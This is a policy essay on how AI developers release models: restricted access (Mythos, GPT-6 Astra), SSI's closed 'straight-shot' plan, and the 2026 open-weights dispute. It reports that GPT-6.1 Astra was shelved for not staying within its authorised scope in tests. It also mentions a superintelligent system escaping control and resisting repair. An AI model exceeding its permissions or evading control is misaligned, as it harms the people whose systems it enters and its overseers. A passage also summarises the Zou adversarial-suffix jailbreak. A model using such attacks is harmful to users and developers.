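OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, but it withheld an ability, whereas Anthropic had at first withheld a whole model. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity, and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, and planned to add paying ChatGPT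 users and developers over the following days, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, though OpenAI planned to expand access and relax these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. This approach let OpenAI sell Astra for other purposes almost at once, but it also made public safety depend on the safeguards from the first week.

OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Choosing users carefully helps much less against this kind of fault, because a hospital with the best intentions could give such a model a narrow task and find that it had entered systems it had no permission to touch. OpenAI lost one release but was not out of the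 market for long, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news broke. Mowshowitz remarked in *AI #196* that the launch had almost got lost among that month's other events.

At the end of November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had also postponed a training run, though Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. Tech Trenches described the pause more narrowly, as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic's misuse filters improve.

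### Who gets in, and when access widens

A developer that restricts a model has to choose who can use it. Project Glasswing favoured organisations whose defences protect many other people: makers of widely used software, a security company and a large bank. For the later Mythos versions, organisations apply and Anthropic judges whether their need is legitimate. Such checks can fail, and Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. But because Anthropic had kept the weights, it could still shut intruders out, which Meta could not do after somebody posted LLaMA online.

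Everyone else gets a filtered version. A separate program, called a classifier, scores how dangerous each request is, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks an answer. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones. If one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous, a filter that catches every dangerous question and misjudges one per cent of the harmless ones would block about 1,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one. Amodei wants zero tolerance for help with biological weapons, so Anthropic accepts many false alarms, and he says that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are. Vetting makes a looser filter reasonable, because people who have passed a check are less likely to ask for something dangerous.

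The developer must also decide when to give more people access. Anthropic released the first Claude when public models had nearly caught up, and Mythos-class models when its filters were ready. A developer could also wait until defenders had fixed the flaws that the model helped them find. These conditions can be met at different times. If a rival publishes an equally capable model before the filters are ready, holding back won't stop attackers from using the rival's model, but it will avoid giving them a second one.

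Restricted release keeps some of the benefits of public sale. Outsiders know that the model exists, and selected users can pay for access and report its faults. It also gives society earlier warning of what AI can do than closed development does. But it only postpones the decision about whether to give everyone else access, and it works best when the danger comes from a few identifiable abilities that a filter can block. If models grew dangerous faster than filters improved, the delays would lengthen, and the developer would come to resemble a closed laboratory that sells to a few chosen customers.

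### Doubts about the delays

Tech Trenches complains that outsiders cannot audit a pause, referring to a training run that Anthropic postponed. Anthropic is the only source for both the original date of that run and the new one. Part of the Mythos delay is easier to confirm, because the April announcement and the June release were public. Only Anthropic can say whether the model was ready in February and whether the company would otherwise have sold it then.

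A rule written in advance would help, because outsiders could check the company's conduct against it. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contains such commitments, but Calvin complained that the third version had abandoned the unilateral promise to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Flexibility may well lead to better decisions, but it leaves the public relying on the company's judgement. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would recognise that situation in time.

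Others suspect that holding models back serves the developer's commercial interests. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become another way of saying "most powerful", and whether warnings about Mythos were cover for a shortage of computing power. A shortage is hard to rule out from the access rules alone, since a company without enough chips to serve millions of people might also begin with 50 large customers. Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's warnings next to its product launches and its November share listing, but admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them. The timing is weak evidence because almost any warning will fall near a launch when a company launches something every few weeks.

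Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list had substantial costs and doesn't see any of them as a scheme, although he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The biology filters are better evidence of sincerity than the Mythos delay, because they irritate paying customers every day, rivals use them to win business, and a shortage of chips would not explain them.

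Restricted access also favours the companies on the list. Big Technology asked who benefits when a handful of firms that already dominate the industry get the most capable models first. One of them, Google, competes with Anthropic. Mythos is a general-purpose model, so unless the terms of access prevent it, a partner could use it for much more than finding security flaws. Anthropic's best answer is that these firms write software much of the world uses. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers get the fix without using Mythos.

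That answer doesn't cover a hospital or small company that runs its own software. Engineers there had to wait until June, and even then the public version came with filters that might block legitimate security work. The argument for making them wait is that an earlier public release would have given attackers the model on the same day. Simultaneous release would probably favour attackers at first, because they need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write repairs and get them installed. A head start for some defenders is better than none, but the others benefit only if the developer gives them access before an unrestricted model of similar ability appears.

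## The case for closed development until the system is ready

OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back a strong model for weeks or months, but Safe Superintelligence (SSI) intends to release nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. Sutskever and his co-founders, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, announced the company on 19 June 2024 (Hetzner, 2024). In their founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, they called it a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning it would go directly to the final system.

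The founders wrote that they would advance AI's abilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They thought they could do both because they would have no product cycles or short-term commercial pressure.

### What a company avoids by selling nothing

Companies that sell AI often launch when their competitors force them to. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever called this a rat race with difficult trade-offs. If a test finds a worrying fault a week before a launch and engineers need two months to find the cause, a company with a product has to weigh the delay against the customers it may lose. OpenAI wrote that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". SSI's rivals would also move ahead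 during a pause, but SSI would have no customers to lose.

Launches may also distort research. Sutskever wanted to explain why models do so well on hard tests but fail at ordinary work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. He suspects the cause lies partly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. He thinks researchers take inspiration from public tests when they choose these tasks, because they want good scores on release day. He compared the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than one who does well after 100.

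Sutskever offered this as a guess about today's models and did not use it to defend SSI, but it supports his case because a laboratory with no release date has less reason to train for the tests. If developers also trained on tasks that resembled safety tests, they would learn less from those tests about how a model behaves elsewhere.

A laboratory without a product can also put nearly all its staff and computing into research, which Sutskever thinks makes up for much of its smaller budget. He argued that companies prefer scaling, meaning training bigger models on more data, because they know they will get something for their money, while research may produce nothing. As a result, he said, everyone started scaling, and there are now more AI companies than ideas.

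Sutskever wants to solve generalisation, the ability to learn from a few examples and apply the lesson reliably in new situations. He thinks people do this far better than models. He also suggested that alignment may be hard because a model that generalises badly may learn human values in a fragile way. If he is right, SSI's capability research is also safety research, which is a good reason to protect it from interruptions. But SSI has published nothing that would let other researchers judge the idea. Sutskever called the company "an attempt" and said it was still finding out whether its ideas were correct.

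Closed development also keeps rivals from learning what works. A company that releases nothing gives competitors no answers to train their own models on. Patel asked whether the first company to release a human-like learner would show everyone else how to build one. Sutskever thought rivals would not see how to do it, but would see that something different was possible, "and that is information". He declined to explain his own ideas about generalisation in the interview, saying that researchers no longer discuss every machine-learning idea freely.

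All this protects SSI from customers and imitators, but not from the race to superintelligence. A company that sells models earns money along the way and can survive finishing second, but SSI has staked everything on one product. If a rival seemed about to get there first, SSI would have a strong motive to cut short its last safety checks. Its founding statement contains no rule for that situation. Sutskever may not think second place would be so bad, since he expects several companies to build very powerful AIs at roughly the same time and then specialise in different kinds of work.

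### Sutskever's doubts

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He saw a lot of merit in avoiding day-to-day competition, but gave two reasons the plan might change. One was the practical concern that superintelligence might take a long time. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. He did not explain why a long wait would be a problem, but few investors or researchers would wait 20 years without seeing anything.

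His other reason was that it is valuable to have the most powerful AI "out there impacting the world". He said people can read an essay about what AI will do and find it interesting, but seeing an AI do it is incomparable. He thought most people who work on AI could not imagine its future power, and compared the difficulty to that of imagining being old and frail. Over the previous year he had come to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". He said this might affect SSI's plans.

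OpenAI wants public use to expose faults. Sutskever mainly wants people to see how powerful AI is, because he expects them to act differently once they do. He predicted that fierce competitors would work together on safety, that governments and the public would want to act, and that AI companies would become "much more paranoid". OpenAI's pause and its call for shared safety standards fit that prediction. But OpenAI's staff could see what its models did without any public release, so this is weaker evidence for showing AI to everyone.

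A company that only wanted to convince people wouldn't need to sell anything, but it would need to let some outsiders use the system freely, because outsiders would have good reason to distrust a demonstration the company had staged itself. Sutskever's second reason therefore supports letting outsiders try SSI's models before development ends, but it doesn't show that SSI needs a mass-market product.

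### What remains of the disagreement

Patel argued that gradual access to superintelligence would spread out its impact and help people prepare. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that companies differed only over "the first thing that you get out of the door".

OpenAI and SSI both plan to release AI gradually, but in different ways. OpenAI releases increasingly capable systems, so it can practise on weak ones first. SSI would develop a highly capable system in private and then gradually give more people access to it. This limits how many people a fault can harm at first, but it gives the developer no practice with weaker systems.

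Sutskever's idea of the first system narrows this difference. He pointed out that a human is not an AGI in the usual sense, since each person lacks a great deal of knowledge and learns on the job. He imagines releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that would know little at first but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error. Unlike most current models, which run with fixed weights, it would keep learning during use, so it would become more capable as more people used it.

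A deployed model might learn very quickly. Patel suggested that copies of the model could learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. If 10,000 copies worked around the clock and pooled everything, the model would gain about 27 years of experience a day. Sutskever agreed that broad deployment could bring very rapid economic growth, but thought the speed was hard to predict.

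Continual learning also makes it harder to say when a system is ready. A laboratory can test a model thoroughly before release, but a year later the model will have learned things that nobody tested. The AI consultant Uri Eliabayev, speaking about SSI to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, warned that constant learning might change a model's nature unexpectedly. SSI would need either safety that survives further learning or close supervision after release, which companies selling hosted access already try to provide. Sutskever hopes for an AI that is robustly aligned to care about sentient life. He would also like some cap on the power of the strongest systems, but said he was not sure how to impose one.

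The two sides still disagree about how capable the first released system should be. OpenAI started with systems whose mistakes it could easily correct, while SSI would start with one that could learn almost any job and would have to get much more right before release. An earlier release would give SSI practice, but it would also show rivals what was possible and bring SSI closer to the market it wants to avoid.

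### Aircraft, software and reactors

Patel also objected that he knew of no other field of engineering in which people had made something safe mainly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash much less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system have become much harder to find. He credited both improvements mostly to use, because people noticed failures and engineers corrected them. Sutskever did not dispute this history, and in his reply about gradual release he accepted Patel's point for everything after the first release.

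Defenders of closed development can argue that use is only part of the reason flying is safe, because manufacturers put a new airliner through ground tests and test flights before regulators let it carry passengers. After a crash, investigators can still recover the wreckage, find the cause and ground similar aircraft. Programmers can likewise repair a flaw in Linux without the software resisting. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, there might be no investigation, and the system might resist repair.

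Sutskever prefers a comparison with nuclear engineering. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him as saying that SSI means "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety. Nuclear engineers cannot rely on meltdowns to learn how to do their work. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, they pulled out the last control rod in stages and compared their readings with Fermi's predictions. But the industry has also learned from accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies changed how they trained reactor operators.

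Fermi could proceed this way because he had a theory that predicted when the chain reaction would sustain itself. Nobody has an equally good theory of how a trained model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Tests can reveal failures, as Singh notes, but they cannot prove that no serious ones remain. Some groups are looking for stronger assurance. The start-up Conjecture has investigated designs that would limit an AI's abilities and make it reason in ways people can follow. The non-profit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence is working on safety mechanisms whose guarantees people could analyse before deployment.

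Until somebody succeeds, a closed laboratory will have trouble finding even ordinary faults if they are rare, because its staff hold far fewer conversations with a model than the public would. Automated tests could run many more, but would cover only the situations that somebody had thought to simulate. Patel's objection is therefore strong for faults that people can survive and repair. It is much weaker for a first failure that nobody could undo, because public use could not teach a developer how to prevent that failure either.

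### DeepMind's years as a research laboratory

DeepMind is a partial precedent for SSI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. For years it was known for research and had no mass-market product of its own. Its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in 2020 its AlphaFold program made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind gave scientists AlphaFold's predictions for free. In September 2022 it published a paper on a chatbot called Sparrow, but did not release the chatbot to the public.

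OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and the combined laboratory built the Gemini models, which power Google's commercial chatbot. Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, told the Guardian in 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the lab for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold, and perhaps cured cancer.

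DeepMind's record supports the claim that researchers can do important work without a product to launch. It also suggests that a company will shield a laboratory from commercial pressure only while the company's own business is secure, since Google protected DeepMind until a competitor threatened Google.

DeepMind was also much less secretive than SSI. Its 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that developers were making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Anyone could use the finding to train a better model with the same amount of computing. A laboratory can therefore help its rivals a good deal without releasing a product, and SSI has avoided this by also publishing no research.

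### What SSI has done since 2024

SSI has stayed small, with roughly 50 employees according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). In 2025 Meta offered to buy the company. Sutskever told Patel that he refused, but that Gross in effect accepted and left for Meta. Sutskever then took over as chief executive. By July 2026 SSI had released no notable models or papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

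On 27 July SSI and the chip-maker Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. NVIDIA (2026) wrote that it had invested in SSI and that its new Vera Rubin systems would let SSI increase its computing power about tenfold. The companies did not disclose the sum, which press reports put at about $5 billion. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, and quotes Sutskever as saying that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". He has said little else in public about the direction of the research.

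In the announcement, SSI still described itself as a straight-shot laboratory with one product, so Sutskever's doubts of the previous November had not changed the official plan. Rivals got a small signal from the deal, because they learned that Nvidia had seen SSI's secret research before investing. But Nvidia also wants to sell SSI chips, so its approval is not independent evidence that the research works.

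A rumour spread in August that SSI was about to release a model. It began when Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in the company, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). On 25 August Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another investor in SSI, posted that he had gained access to a new model and that it would be the year's most important release. He did not name the model or its developer. The next day Globes described a system that could update its weights while reading a document, but its report relied on unnamed experts and a post about an anonymous company. SSI did not confirm any of these claims.

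That autumn, the forecasting company FutureSearch noted that no launch had followed in August. No credible report of a release had appeared by early December. FutureSearch had cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38 per cent to 8. It gave a 42 per cent chance that SSI would show the public nothing before the end of 2028. These numbers are rough guesses, and FutureSearch made at least one error in its evidence. It treated the Patel interview as a recent softening of SSI's position and dated it to July 2026, whereas 机器之心 dates it to November 2025.

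Globes also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It named no source, so this too remains a rumour. If it is true, SSI has less protection from commercial pressure than its founders promised, because without customers it still depends on investors who are willing to wait.

### Other laboratories without products

Few other new research laboratories have promised to wait for superintelligence. Of the 29 that The Economist counted, only slightly more than half had published code, according to Singh, but several are starting to seek customers. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, already offers Tinker, a platform for researchers and developers to fine-tune models.

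Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean co-founded in 2026, has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. Its 43 staff have run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents tried to improve its models and infrastructure. Sutskever complained to Patel that the whole industry had become locked into the idea of self-improving AI, and said there was something better to build. Discovery Loop and SSI therefore have little in common except that neither has a mass-market product, and Discovery Loop is not known to have committed to staying without one.

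## The case for publishing the weights

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published the best-known defence of open release, an open letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. A month earlier, SSI's founders had promised to release nothing until they had built safe superintelligence. Meta had just released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and came close to the best closed models of the day. Zuckerberg compared AI to operating systems. Companies had built their own closed versions of Unix, until Linux, which anyone could modify, overtook them. He expected open AI models to overtake closed ones in the same way.

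Supporters of open weights make several largely independent arguments. Someone can agree that open models are cheaper, for instance, and still doubt that they are safer.

### Outside scrutiny

A researcher with hosted access can send a model questions and read its answers. With the weights, she can also record the numbers that pass through the model as it works, change some of them and see how the answer changes. She can retrain the model to find out which behaviors persist, and repeat an experiment years later on an identical copy, whereas a company may update or retire a hosted model halfway through a study.

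In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models, including one built on Meta's LLaMA, to calculate which characters, added to the end of a forbidden request, would make the model most likely to comply. The resulting strings looked like gibberish, but many also worked on GPT-3.5, whose weights the researchers had never seen. They rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. Publishing the results revealed a weakness in the companies' products, both to the companies and to everyone else who read the paper.

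In July 2026, companies across the industry signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and that open-source software had already shown transparency to be more secure than obscurity. The comparison is only partly sound, because published weights help outsiders find faults more than they help anyone repair them. A programmer can read a faulty line of Linux, correct it and send the correction to every user. Nobody can read a model's weights like that, and a researcher who discovers a dangerous behaviour often can't tell which weights produce it. The developer can train a better version, but people with the old one don't have to switch.

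The research case for publishing weights assumes that what researchers learn from an open model also holds for the strongest closed ones. Zou's attack shows that some findings carry over. But if Anthropic is right that the worst problems appear only in the most capable models, outsiders can't study those problems until someone publishes the weights of such a model.

### No single owner

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that AI systems would come to hold most of human knowledge and culture, so everyone should be able to contribute to them. He accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Mistral made a similar argument when it published its first model that September, promising an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly".

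When only one company hosts a model, it sets the price and the terms of use. If the weights are public, customers who dislike those terms can take the same model to another host or run it themselves, and each host has to consider this when it sets its price and terms. Zuckerberg traced his support for publishing weights to Meta's years of building apps under Apple's rules.

A government can also use a host's control over a model to cut off its users. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models, as Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported. Critics said Anthropic's own warnings had helped bring about the ban. Whoever was at fault, a European firm that had built its product on Fable would have lost access to the model, while a firm running a downloaded model could have kept working.

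But open weights spread control over existing models much more widely than control over future ones. Few users could afford to train a new model, so if the publisher stops releasing them, users are left with a last version that slowly goes out of date.

### Cheap use and private use

Any company with enough chips can host an open model without having to recover the cost of training it, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. Zuckerberg claimed that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model on their own machines for about half the cost of using GPT-4o.

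Developers who publish weights often publish their methods too, which can lower costs elsewhere. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model and charged one yuan per million tokens to run it. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that was about a seventh of the cost of one of Meta's Llama 3 models and a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's. A model stores data about the text it has already processed, and DeepSeek had found a way to do this with 5 to 13 per cent of the usual memory. It published the design for anyone to copy. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices, though Liang thought they were selling at a loss.

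Open weights also let a hospital run a model on its own computers, so that patients' records never reach an AI company. Running a model this way is seldom cheap for a small user. Eight rented chips at $2 an hour each cost about $140,000 a year, whether they are busy or idle. A clinic with a few hundred questions a day would pay far less to a company that hosts the same open model for many customers, but its records would then leave the building. Large organisations with steady work are most likely to get both privacy and low cost.

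### Arming the defenders

Zuckerberg also argued that open weights would make the world safer from deliberate misuse. If everyone has models of roughly the same generation, he reasoned, governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check by running many more copies. The 2026 letter likewise argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

This argument is most plausible in computer security. A bank could use a thousand copies of a model to search its software for flaws without showing the code to anyone. It would also avoid the filters on products such as Fable and Astra, which sometimes flag defensive work as an attack. Attackers could use the same model and remove its safeguards, but they would have fewer machines to run it on.

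Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he gives the example of biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Extra computing might help to design a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate hundreds of millions. Zuckerberg's argument works for attacks that defenders can counter with more computing, but there is no reason to expect every attack to be of that kind.

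### Influence through adoption

Governments care about open weights partly because engineers get used to the models they can download. Engineers write tools for these models, train specialised versions and choose chips that run them well. The 2026 signatories told Washington that the United States would lead in AI by spreading the technology into factories, hospitals and farms, and that no single frontier model would determine which country led.

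Liang made a Chinese case for publishing the weights in July 2024. He said Chinese companies had spent 30 years waiting for others to invent things and then making money from applications, and he wanted China to contribute. He attributed Nvidia's strength to the joint work of a whole Western technical community. Chinese chipmakers, he said, had no such community and only second-hand information, so he wanted to build an ecosystem around DeepSeek's models.

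His other reasons were more specific to DeepSeek. He thought that "moats created by closed source are temporary", since even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as its staff and what they had learned, and said that talented engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing. Later in the same interview, he was less sure that moats are temporary. He said that copying takes time and money even where there are no secrets, so an existing lead is "quite wide".

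This list does not include safety. ChinaTalk pointed out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions only curiosity about AGI. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* examined the leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors in 2026 and found that the dangers of AGI never came up. Zuckerberg and the American signatories say that open weights make AI safer, but DeepSeek, the developer most associated with open weights in China, publishes for reasons that would apply equally well if open weights made AI more dangerous.

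This kind of influence also differs from control. Liang's interviewer remarked in 2024 that most Chinese companies copied the Llama design for their applications. This improved Meta's standing among engineers but also gave its competitors a free start. When DeepSeek's R1 impressed the world in January 2025, LeCun said that open models were overtaking closed ones, not that China was overtaking America, and that DeepSeek had benefited from open work such as Llama. A country that hosts its models can cut off foreign users, as Washington did in June 2026, and this gives it leverage for as long as those users depend on the models. But each time it uses that leverage, it gives them a reason to switch to open weights from another supplier.

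### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unsettled Silicon Valley with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* describes reports from around 20 July that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

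Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objected the next day. He called the Chinese models excellent and said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Axios counted OpenAI and Anthropic, both Nvidia customers, among the companies lobbying to shut those models out. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

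Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, signed the industry letter published on 24 July, and Huang shared it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026). The signatories did not mention China. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. They wanted the government to address those risks without banning open weights, avoid "premature restrictions", and give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, which also signed, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

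OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so later. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Meta, Amazon, Mistral and SpaceX. OpenAI's signature looks odd so soon after the Axios reports, but it committed the company to little, since no signatory promised to publish anything. Nvidia had an obvious interest too, since people who run open models need chips.

In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) was surprised that the signatories also defended distillation. They called it a widely used way to improve and test models, and wanted the law to deal separately with unlawful copying of closed models. Many of the companies that signed build products on open models, some of which were trained partly on other models' answers.

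Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his without making anyone safer, because terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than America's and use it for military superiority or extreme repression. Whether such a model had open weights was irrelevant to him. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. Open weights could make these risks worse, because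 nobody can monitor or recall them.

He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. He accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought even the Chinese Communist Party might cooperate against biological weapons.

These measures would greatly hinder the release of open weights, though none of them is a ban. The strongest open models of 2026 came mostly from China, and Liang had said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". (In the leaked minutes he also said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", a workaround of the kind Amodei wants to stop.) Mandatory tests might matter even more. A hosted model can pass with its filters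 switched on, but testers would have to assume that users of an open model will remove its safeguards, so an equally capable model could pass when closed and fail when open. Amodei would leave that to the evidence, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open models safer. The signatories would call the same result a restriction on openness. The underlying disagreement is whether a developer should have to show that a capable model is safe before publishing it, or a government should have to show harm before stopping it.

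The July reports described measures that the administration was considering but had not decided on. When Willison summarised the quarrel on 2 August, he still treated restrictions as something the signatories hoped to prevent. Policy had advanced on pre-release testing instead. Amodei wrote that the administration had moved towards such tests in recent months, and that recent industry proposals would apply them to the most capable models from any country, open or closed, and exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities.

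### Would compulsory openness slow AI down?

On 28 July, the day after Amodei's reply, staff of frontier AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories, including Amodei and Sutskever, asked Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei published his own essay on pacing on 12 September, and Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure in San Francisco, replied the same day. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) asked Amodei to call for a law requiring open weights for any AI model that a company offers to the public. Under this law, Anthropic would have had to publish the weights of Fable, and OpenAI those of Astra, on the day each model was released. Models that a company used only internally or for research would be exempt.

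Gold believes that the leading laboratories would capture ordinary regulation. They would help write the rules because nobody else understands the details, and every incident would lead to another rule that only companies with large legal teams could follow. Sacks makes much the same charge against Amodei, whose strategy he called "regulatory capture" in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in August. Unlike Sacks, Gold thinks Amodei is sincere, and wants a rule too simple for anyone to bend.

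Gold says little about how his law would slow development, but the "real sacrifice" he asks of Anthropic suggests that it would do so by reducing developers' profits. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model, then sells tokens for $10 per million and spends $4 per million to produce them. It recovers the training cost after selling about 167 trillion tokens. Under Gold's law, other hosts could sell the same model for a little over $4. If competition cut the developer's margin from $6 to 50 cents, it would have to sell 2,000 trillion tokens to recover that cost, twelve times as many. Investors would probably pay for fewer and smaller training runs.

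That effect is real, but it would be stronger for some companies than others. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling models, while Google could keep paying for training with advertising revenue. The law might therefore leave frontier development to a few very large companies with other income, which is close to the outcome Gold wants to avoid. Rivals could also start building on the weights the day they were published, and might advance faster as a result.

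The exemption for internal models is a bigger loophole. A developer that could earn little by offering its best model to the public would have a reason to keep it internal, use it to build the next one, and sell only weaker models or things the strong one had made. This would move the developer towards closed development, and the public would know less about what it had. A court would also have to decide what counts as an offer to the public, although Gold wrote that there would be "nothing in it to game or dodge". Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos preview only to chosen organisations, and could presumably have sold it to ten times as many.

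Gold's law also has no exception for dangerous models. A careful company that believed its model could help someone make a biological weapon could no longer sell it behind a filter. It would have to publish the weights or withhold the model from the public, while a careless competitor would publish. The law would probably slow the release of hosted products and shrink some training budgets. There is much less reason to expect it to slow progress inside the laboratories, where Amodei and the July signatories thought the danger was growing.

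### Meta's changes of course

Critics say that companies publish weights only while doing so helps their business, and Meta is their main example. Zuckerberg has been open about the business reasons. In 2024 he wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would for a company like OpenAI. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and build tools for it, and Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. He had also told Dwarkesh Patel that April that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and release no longer seemed responsible.

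Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Zuckerberg set up a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang, whom he had recruited from the data company Scale AI. Meta's stated policy changed later, on 30 July. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but wrote that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave investors another reason for caution that day, saying that publishing very large models might mainly help competitors.

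Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, in April 2026. In July it signed the industry letter. In August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged Washington to lower the barriers for open models, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). In October Meta released its most capable models yet, the two versions of Muse Wonder, as hosted products.

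Meta still publishes model weights, but no longer those of its best models. Safety could explain this. So could money, since Meta now sells API access to Muse Wonder and the 2024 argument that publishing doesn't reduce its revenue no longer holds. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company's most capable model is usually both its most dangerous and its most valuable. Meta could show that safety came first by publishing a strong model that was plainly harmless and would have sold well, but its 2026 releases don't include an obvious example.

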